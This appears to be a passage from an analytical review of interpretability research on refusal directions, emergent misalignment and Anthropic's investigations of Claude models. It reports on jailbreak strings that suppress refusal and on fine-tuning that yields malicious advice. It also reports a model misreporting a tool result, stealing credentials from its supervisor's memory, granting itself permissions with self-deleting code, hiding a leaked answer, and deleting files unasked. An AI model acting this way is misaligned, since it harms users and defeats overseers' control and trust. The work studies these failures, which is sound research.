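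Directions at right angles to each other need not be separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along the other. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By training directions to meet this condition, they found several that barely affected one another and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction.

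This is good evidence against a single mechanism, but it isn't conclusive. An optimiser can find directions that change the output even if the model doesn't normally use them. To address this, the researchers trained strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, reduced the activations along one of the new directions. The strings got the model to comply 36% of the time. But the researchers had also trained them to produce compliance, so the experiment shows only that a prompt can affect this direction, and something else may have changed the answers.

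Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. They computed one direction from each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

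Removing the directions gave a different picture. The table shows the percentage of refused harmful requests that the models no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From requests for help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

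The mixture is a single direction, so these results support Arditi and colleagues as much as they count against them. A direction computed from requests about crime probably reflects crime as well as what all refusals have in common, and mixing the categories should average out the subject matter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it cannot answer. The difference between average activations included the topic of the question, whereas a trained probe mostly detected the words that open a refusal. The number of refusal directions a model appears to have therefore depends partly on how researchers look for them.

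Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine the directions, and found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for just two kinds, which share a commitment to refuse that becomes specific to each kind in the final layers.

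Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for the later step of whether to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. Someone who examined only the refusal direction after such a jailbreak could not tell whether the model had failed to detect the harm or had detected it and complied anyway.

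### Effects by layer, block and neuron

Ganguli and Moraffah divided the model into parts and measured how much each part contributed to the response to a harmful prompt, rather than looking for directions. They tested six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and each was paired with a harmless counterpart. As in the bomb and book example, the indirect effect (IE) of a part is how much closer the output moves to the harmless one when that part takes its values from the harmless run. The maximum IE is 2, and an IE of 0.15 means the swap moved at least 7.5 percentage points of probability from some tokens to others.

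| Part swapped | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | Near 0 in middle layers, positive in late layers, negative in the last layer |
| MLP block | In late layers, about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B |
| Attention block | Near 0 in most layers, strongly negative in the first |
| Small slice of an MLP block | Around 0.0001, with no significant peak in most models |

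Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP blocks are the main cause of harmful answers. They propose that these blocks send a signal to the last layer, where a small set of neurons acts as a gate.

Ganguli and Moraffah's measure counts any movement towards the harmless twin's output, even if it is unrelated to harm. On the bomb prompt, the most likely next token from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "calor". A swap at layer 22, which had an effect of 0.26, changed it to "shelter". They interpret such changes as the model getting past its safeguards, but neither token begins a refusal or a set of instructions, so the swap may only have changed the subject.

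It is also unclear whether the parts with positive effects cause harmful answers or refusals. A chat model usually refuses the harmful prompt and answers its harmless twin, so moving the first output towards the second may mean removing a refusal. Four of the six models are base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they can continue a harmful prompt without any refusal mechanism having failed.

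The layer results are also puzzling. Ganguli and Moraffah say they replaced all the hidden states at a layer with those from the harmless run. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, everything after that layer should match the harmless run, and the effect should equal the full distance between the harmful and harmless outputs, whichever layer they replace. But the effects are near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last ones, which suggests that they replaced less than they describe.

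### Why null results for neurons do not show a sparse cause

Ganguli and Moraffah infer that a "highly sparse" set of neurons is responsible for harmful answers, because swapping individual neurons had no significant effect while swapping whole blocks and layers did. This inference is backwards, because if a few neurons produced most of the effect, swapping one of them should usually have a large effect.

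Suppose an MLP block has an indirect effect of 0.15, and a researcher divides it into 1,000 neuron blocks and swaps each one separately, with measurement noise of 0.001. If every neuron block contributes equally, each has an effect of 0.00015, which is too small to detect above the noise. If ten neuron blocks have an effect of 0.015 each and the rest have none, the total is the same, but each of the ten is 15 times the noise and easy to find. Many small contributions would therefore produce no significant individual effects. Reducing the noise to half the size of a 0.00015 effect would take about 180 times as many prompt pairs.

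The published numbers roughly fit this reading. Ganguli and Moraffah give an example of a layer with 1,024 neuron blocks. If each block had an effect of 0.0001, the effects would add up to about 0.1, not far from the 0.15 measured for late MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-7B. But the neuron-level values they plot appear to be averages, and in the invented example the average is 0.00015 whether the cause is ten neuron blocks or a thousand. Averages of this size don't favour either reading, so a plot of the individual effects would be much more informative.

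Adding up the effects assumes that the neuron blocks do not interact. In full,

IE(all) = IE(1) + IE(2) + … + IE(1,000) + interactions

and the last term may be large. A small set of neurons could escape detection if they back each other up, as the name movers and their backups do in GPT-2. This is the best case for a sparse cause, but Ganguli and Moraffah would need to swap neurons in combination to support it. Neurons that work only in combination, as in an AND arrangement, would instead make the sum too large.

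Even neurons that act independently can appear to interact when their effects are measured in probabilities. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 6 logits, no other token is likely, and 60 neurons each contribute 0.1 to the lead. The probability of "Sorry" is 0.9975. Removing one neuron lowers it by about 0.00026, so the 60 separate effects add up to only 0.016. Removing all 60 together lowers it by 0.50, more than 30 times that sum. Sixty neurons could therefore produce individual effects as small as those Ganguli and Moraffah measured. Measuring logits instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

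Researchers can check whether effects add up. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did so in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an early application of this kind of analysis to language models. They studied gender bias, such as a preference for "she" after "The nurse said that", mainly in GPT-2. They compared the sum of the effects of changing each attention head separately with the effect of changing all the heads at once. The two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, so the heads acted almost independently. Ganguli and Moraffah could make the same comparison between an MLP block and its slices.

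### Removing growing sets of neurons

A better way to decide between a sparse cause and many small ones is to remove larger and larger sets of neurons, first in order of importance and then at random. In the invented example, with no interactions, swapping would give these results:

| Neuron blocks swapped | If ten strong ones carry the effect | If all 1,000 contribute equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 highest-ranked | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
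| 100 highest-ranked | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100 at random, on average | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| All 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random sets alone, the spread of effects distinguishes the two cases, but the average effect doesn't. If ten neuron blocks carry the whole effect, about 35% of random sets of 100 will contain none of them and have no effect. The ranking should also come from different prompts than the final test. Otherwise, some neurons may rank highest only because of noise.

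Vig and colleagues ran the ranked half of this experiment on GPT-2 small and found that 10 of its 144 attention heads matched the effect of all 144. Some of the other 134 heads reduced the effect and could cancel others that added to it, so the result does not show that those 134 did nothing.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ran both halves on refusal in Qwen3-4B, a model with 350,208 MLP neurons. They ranked each neuron by

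importance = c × Δa

where c is how strongly the neuron's output favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer, and Δa is how much its activation changes between two versions of a prompt. They then removed neurons and measured the refusal gap, which is the average logit of the refusal words minus that of the compliant words. These are the results on 200 harmful requests that they had not used for the ranking:

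| Neurons removed | Change in refusal gap |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | −1.8% |
| Top 20 | −39.7% |
| Top 50 | −56.6% |
| Top 100 | −64.3% |
| Top 200 | −71.3% |
| 50 at random | +0.2% |

The refusal gap in this model depends on a small set of neurons. Removing the top 50, which are 0.014% of the total, more than halves the gap, while removing 50 random ones does nothing. The ranking is also stable. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons separately on two halves of their prompts, 47 of the top 50 were the same. But removing just the top ten had almost no effect on the new requests, so someone who tested only those ten might have reported that no small set of neurons mattered.

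A small set of neurons can control the refusal gap without controlling whether the model refuses. When Liu and colleagues removed the top 50 neurons and tested 520 harmful requests, the form of 80% of the responses changed, but they counted only three answers as harmful compliance, all with disclaimers. Usually the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. They conclude that the 50 neurons determine the wording of a refusal, and that the underlying caution is spread across other parts of the model. In a smaller test, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as switching to compliance after the same removal, so they presumably used a looser definition of compliance. An investigator who measured only the first word of the answer could wrongly conclude that these neurons cause the refusal itself.

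The concentration also varies between models and behaviours. Removing 50 neurons lowered the refusal gap by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but Liu and colleagues report that it had no effect in another Gemma model. Of the eight behaviours they tested in Qwen3-4B, only refusal and agreement with a user's false claims depended on the neurons the method found. For the other six, including factual recall and arithmetic, removing the top 50 neurons had no effect, even though those neurons had high importance scores.

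Liu and colleagues also tested whether the effects of removing neurons add up. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of removing two neurons together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 2% on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of removing the top 1,000 neurons was 37% larger than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test on pairs is informative only when individual effects are larger than the noise. It therefore cannot settle whether effects as small as those in Ganguli and Moraffah's study add up.

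A related comparison in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) shows why removal experiments should also measure unrelated abilities. Switching off the neurons ranked as most important for safety raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13% on average, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2%. But switching off the ranked neurons also reduced mathematics accuracy by 18%, compared with 7% for the random ones. Some of the loss of safety may therefore have come from general damage to the model.

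### How the unit of analysis changes the number of causes

Each slice that Ganguli and Moraffah swapped is, according to their formula, a few neighbouring coordinates of an MLP block's output vector, so it is a different unit from Liu and colleagues' neurons. Ganguli and Moraffah assumed that neurons with related functions sit next to each other, and they say that future experiments should drop this assumption. A direction usually involves all of a vector's coordinates, so dividing the vector into slices also divides the direction.

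In the invented example, all of the 0.15 might come from one direction spread evenly over 2,000 coordinates. Swapping one pair of coordinates at a time would transfer a thousandth of the difference along that direction, and the researcher would again measure 1,000 effects of 0.00015. Results that suggest many small causes could therefore come from a single direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues found. The best test would be to swap the activation's value along the suspected direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged.

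A single direction can likewise have many contributors. Because an activation x is the sum of the token's embedding e and the component outputs c, its strength along a direction r is also a sum:

r · x = r · e + r · c₁ + r · c₂ + … + r · cₙ

Removing the refusal direction removes all these contributions at once, which can have a large effect even if each contribution is small. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction in a small Qwen model. When they added a string of text that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the heads attended to the string instead of the request, and their contributions fell sharply.

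Intervening on larger units makes causes look even simpler. Every effect of the prompt on the answer passes through the residual stream, so replacing the whole stream at any layer will change the answer, however many mechanisms contributed to it. Such a replacement may support the claim that "layer 22 caused the harmful answer" but give very little evidence about how many mechanisms were involved.

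The refusal direction is most useful in an investigation when the test is matched to the incident. Adding the direction while the model processes a harmful prompt proves little, because a large enough addition makes a model refuse even harmless questions, such as one about yoga. An investigator would learn more by finding a plainly worded version of the request that the model refuses, then running the original prompt with the activation along the direction raised only to the level it reaches on the plain version. If the model then refuses, the weak refusal signal was a but-for cause of the harmful answer. The investigator would still have to find out why the signal was weak. Attention heads may have attended to the wrong words, as in the small Qwen model, or the model may not yet have pieced together the harmful request, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak.

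## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning, traced to a few internal directions

The refusal direction affects only whether a model answers a request, but other directions seem to influence its behaviour much more widely. Researchers found them while studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on one kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment is the strongest case so far for attributing a failure to one mechanism, because several teams have both produced and suppressed the misbehaviour by changing a single direction in activation space.

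### From insecure code to malicious advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in GPT-4o in 2025. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

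In the usual test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is coherent. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites original misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the rate for identical answers.

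*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues, in a 2026 journal version of their paper, stressed that the effect differs from a jailbreak. A fine-tuned model can still refuse openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions, so a weakened refusal signal is not an obvious explanation.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its mechanism. (A different Wang led the work on the GPT-2 circuit.) They found that training on bad advice about health, law, money or cars produced the effect even more effectively than training on insecure code. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

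They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and calculated, for each feature,

change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and tested each one by steering, or adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They limited the strength of steering for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

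Feature 10, numbered by its rank in the list of increases, was the strongest of the ten. On ordinary text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. The researchers named it the toxic persona feature, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Across the training subjects the researchers compared, the increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

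One proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, it can make them more likely by strengthening a malicious character, which then affects the model's answers on every other subject too.

Even in OpenAI's own results, the toxic persona does not account for all the misbehaviour. Of the other nine features, six concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as satire, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do, and three concern fiction and narrative. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

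Wang and colleagues also found misaligned answers that the toxic persona does not explain. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, it gave a mix of incoherent and misaligned answers, but feature 10 was not very active. They concluded that this was probably a different effect. Someone who saw only the misaligned answers could easily have blamed the wrong mechanism.

### A direction shared by several models

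Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar direction without a sparse autoencoder. They applied the comparison that Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal to a fine-tuned model's answers:

v = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

To ablate this direction, a researcher removes the part of each activation x that lies along it:

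x′ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, adding v to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating v made many different misaligned models more aligned. The directions from models trained on different datasets were also alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

A model can become more aligned without returning to normal. The same method also produced separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, and some of the small weight changes made by fine-tuning appeared to be specific to one kind.

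### Producing, stopping and explaining the behaviour

Even if a direction is enough to produce the misbehaviour and removing that direction stops it, this does not show that the fine-tuned model was using the direction when it misbehaved.

There is very good evidence that one direction can be enough. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's approach on four open models. They chose features whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment and steered with each one separately.

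| Model | Features tested | Features that produced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

Randomly chosen features that had also changed during fine-tuning almost never had this effect. But nine different features were each enough to produce misaligned answers in Gemma 3, so showing that a feature is sufficient does not identify a single cause. Steering with the strongest of the nine had a larger effect than the fine-tuning it was meant to explain. It produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model.

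The evidence that these features are necessary for misalignment is mixed. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%, but subtracting the feature that best produced misalignment in that model did not reliably suppress it. Vetter and colleagues also suppressed misalignment by *adding* features. In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had weakened this feature, but it would be odd to conclude that this caused the model's malicious answers, since an intervention can stop a behaviour without reversing its cause.

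Unlike negative steering, ablation doesn't push the model the opposite way, so the results from Soligo and colleagues support the claim that the direction they identified was necessary for part of the misbehaviour in the models they tested.

It is harder to establish whether the fine-tuned model used the direction. Suppose a feature has an average strength of 1 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. Raising it to 10 in the original model produces misaligned answers, and lowering it to −5 in the fine-tuned model stops them. Neither experiment tests the change from 1 to 3 that fine-tuning made. A closer test would be to set the feature to 3 in the original model and to 1 in the fine-tuned model, then measure how much of the misbehaviour appears in the first and disappears in the second.

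Such a test could give a weaker result. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature had already increased substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The feature had also increased in a version of GPT-4o that they trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero as well. Increases of this size are evidently not enough to cause measurable misalignment. The feature's increase after fine-tuning is good evidence that it was involved in the misbehaviour, but how much of the misbehaviour it caused remains uncertain, and fine-tuning may have changed other things that the autoencoder cannot represent.

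### Directions that do not transfer

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether different fine-tuned models share a direction. Most of the similar directions had come from models trained on bad advice, so they added models trained on insecure code and on other data in code format. They also rewrote two datasets as programming exercises: the medical advice and a set of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The table gives the cosine similarity between pairs of directions, averaged over layers.

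| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect these directions more than its subject does. Directions from models trained on medical advice and on musical taste were more alike than those from models trained on two versions of the same medical advice. When Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model, misalignment increased, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. Investigators therefore cannot assume that a direction from one published model explains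 another.

Li and colleagues instead favour the explanation that misbehaviour spreads to prompts the original model already represents as similar to the training data. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt, using activations from before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

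This explanation predicts which questions will draw bad answers. It explains much less about the computation that makes those answers malicious, so it is compatible with an account based on directions. Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account, because prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such relationship with distance. That is good evidence against a complete change of character. But fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, and then both accounts would be right. The advice datasets also have a confounding factor, because the closer prompts tended to be more open-ended and so left more room for a malicious answer.

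Other replications have had mixed results. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and on the educational version of the same code. Training on the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%, against 1.8 to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against further training on bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, retraining on bad advice made the model misaligned again. They also found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

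Much of this work on open models uses low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Restricting the weight changes might itself favour a compact internal change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B and calls the resulting misalignment "method-conditional".

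### Many contributions to one direction

Even where a direction controls the misbehaviour, other components have to produce that direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced it to attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. For each version, they calculated a misalignment direction at layer 23. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that direction.

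The researchers selected the five heads with the largest effects in each version, out of the 368 before that layer. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. The researchers then did the reverse, giving those five heads in the fine-tuned model the outputs they would have had in the original.

| Training data | Shift towards the direction that five heads reproduced | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing five random heads |
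|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 22% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 48% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 52% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The first column of percentages is the average shift that the five heads caused in the original model, divided by the full difference between the two models. In all three versions, about half or more of that difference came from elsewhere or from interactions. Between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned after the replacement, so the five heads are important contributors but not the whole mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim to have found a complete or minimal circuit. They measured these rates on only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. The heads may also be passing on changes from earlier layers.

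The cause of misalignment is also spread across the training data behind a direction. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000 and found mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure. This suggests that in a dataset of entirely insecure code, a developer could correct any single example, and probably a thousand, without preventing misalignment, so no single example is a but-for cause, although the dataset as a whole clearly is.

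Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might originally have taught a model these features. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these pages did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. They also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random pages. Both the subject and the form of the examples seem to matter. The pages came from a public collection, and nobody outside the developers knows whether the models had trained on them.

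### The case for naming a bottleneck

One reply is that a cause can have many causes of its own. Suppose fifty farms pollute a stream, and the polluted water reaches a town through one pipe. An engineer can reasonably say that the pollution arrives through the pipe, and can protect the town by closing it, without investigating every farm. Likewise, if thousands of training examples and dozens of attention heads affect a model's answers only by strengthening one direction, that direction is a real cause, and naming it is useful because intervening there would work.

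The argument requires a specific bottleneck, because otherwise an investigator could name the entire residual stream as one. There must also be no other route around the bottleneck.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come close to testing both. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and found 20 features at layer 20 that could both produce and suppress misalignment. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing those features:

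total loss = ordinary training loss + λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's strength in the model during training, z₀ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula applies to features that misalignment strengthens, and the researchers reversed the subtraction for features that misalignment weakens. The penalty only discourages the change that fine-tuning would have made to a feature, so unlike steering, it does not push the feature far beyond its normal range.

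Without the penalty, 40% of answers on unrelated subjects were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent at that strength. Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as well as they did without the penalty, so the features were fairly specific to the broad misbehaviour. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have the same effect.

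This strongly supports the bottleneck argument, but the bottleneck is a set of 20 features, and blocking more features reduced misalignment further. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It returned even when they froze every layer after layer 20, so it did not depend on later layers learning to work around the block. Misalignment disappeared again when they replaced the whole activation at layer 20 with the original model's. They also found new features at that layer that could control misalignment, and blocking both the old and new sets kept the rate lower. The misalignment had apparently returned through other directions in the same layer.

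Nadaf's results show a different limit, which is that a developer can know where a behaviour passes through the activations without knowing which weights to change. Before any fine-tuning, he extracted a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B by giving the model identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the directions were less specific than the 20 features in Llama. Removing them from the weight updates instead had no effect (26.6% misaligned, against 26.7%), and three attempts to edit them out of the weights after fine-tuning also failed.

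The rerouting in Llama resembles the backup heads in GPT-2, except that the alternative forms during training. The rerouting doesn't show that the 20 features were idle in the model that misbehaved, because that model was trained without the penalty. An investigator could still report that fine-tuning acted largely through those features, and that restraining them during the original run would have prevented most of the misaligned answers. But it would be wrong to say that the misbehaviour could only have arisen through them. To prevent a recurrence, a developer would also have to change the training data.

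## Anthropic's internal investigations of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the models in those fine-tuning studies misbehaved because researchers had trained them to. Developers also find misbehaviour they did not intend, and for a closed model only they have the weights and training data needed to look for its cause. Anthropic describes some of this work in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. It goes into detail in two cards from 2026, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 and the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

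### Answer thrashing

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a problem and then kept writing a different one, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In an example from its *System Card* (2026), the model calculates that a triangle's area is 24 cm² but repeatedly writes 48. It writes that a demon has possessed it, calculates 24 again and gives 48 as its final answer.

The triangle problem was labeled with the wrong answer, 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to trace the model's "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question. They also used an activation oracle, an early version of the model that they had fine-tuned to describe activations in words. Its description of one activation from the question included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

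Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and the graph is good evidence about where the 48 came from. But Anthropic does not report switching off the "say 48" feature or retraining the model with the correct label, so we don't know whether the feature or the incorrect label was a but-for cause. The graph also explains only part of the behaviour. Memorisation could explain why the model wrote 48, but not why it identified the error and then repeatedly failed to correct it.

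Two months later, Anthropic revised the training explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports thrashing on variable names in code, which are not answers to anything. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general can cause it. The original explanation may still be right about the triangle, because the cause of one episode need not be the cause of the tendency. (The tendency was weak in any case. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts.)

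A feature for panic and anxiety was active when Opus 4.6 thrashed, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress, so its activity alone does not show that panic was responsible. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 examples and found that representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, then fell when it recovered. This timing suggests that these representations were a response to the first error, though they could have prolonged the thrashing.

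### A misreported tool result

In another investigation, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer is 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

The attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, attention to the tool's output promoted a number ending in 92, but attention to the earlier computation promoted one ending in 91 and had a stronger effect. Deception features became active after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. The researchers concluded that the model had inserted the number without intending to deceive, then recognised that its report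 was misleading.

An investigator who looked only at a list of active features might have reported deliberate deception. The attribution graph is better evidence because it shows what contributed to the number itself. However, it explains why the model wrote 491 better than why the model attributed 491 to the tool. The model could have used its own answer and still reported that the tool's answer was different. Anthropic does not trace why the model omitted this, and attribution graphs are poorly suited to explaining omissions.

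### Destructive and unauthorised actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks, risky code and persisting after failure were active during the search. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

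In two rarer episodes, the model also covered up what it had done. In one, it gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that deleted itself afterwards. In the other, a search that was too broad returned an answer the model had been told not to look up, and the model submitted the leaked value with a widened margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in both episodes, but no concerning features were active when the model wrote the broad search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was too broad by accident. That is plausible, though the sparse autoencoder may have missed a relevant feature.

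The researchers ran causal experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. They cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue them many times while steering it with various vectors, including vectors for emotions and for personality traits. They had extracted the emotion vectors from activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions.

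| Vector added | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions somewhat surprising. It suspects that they push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and careful personalities make it stop and consider the risk. A matching pattern appeared in transcripts without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before the model paused to think in a similar transcript, while vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active.

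Anthropic plots the sizes of these effects with 95% confidence intervals but gives no figures for them in its text. Each plotted effect is a difference between two kinds of steering:

effect = rate with the vector added − rate with the vector subtracted

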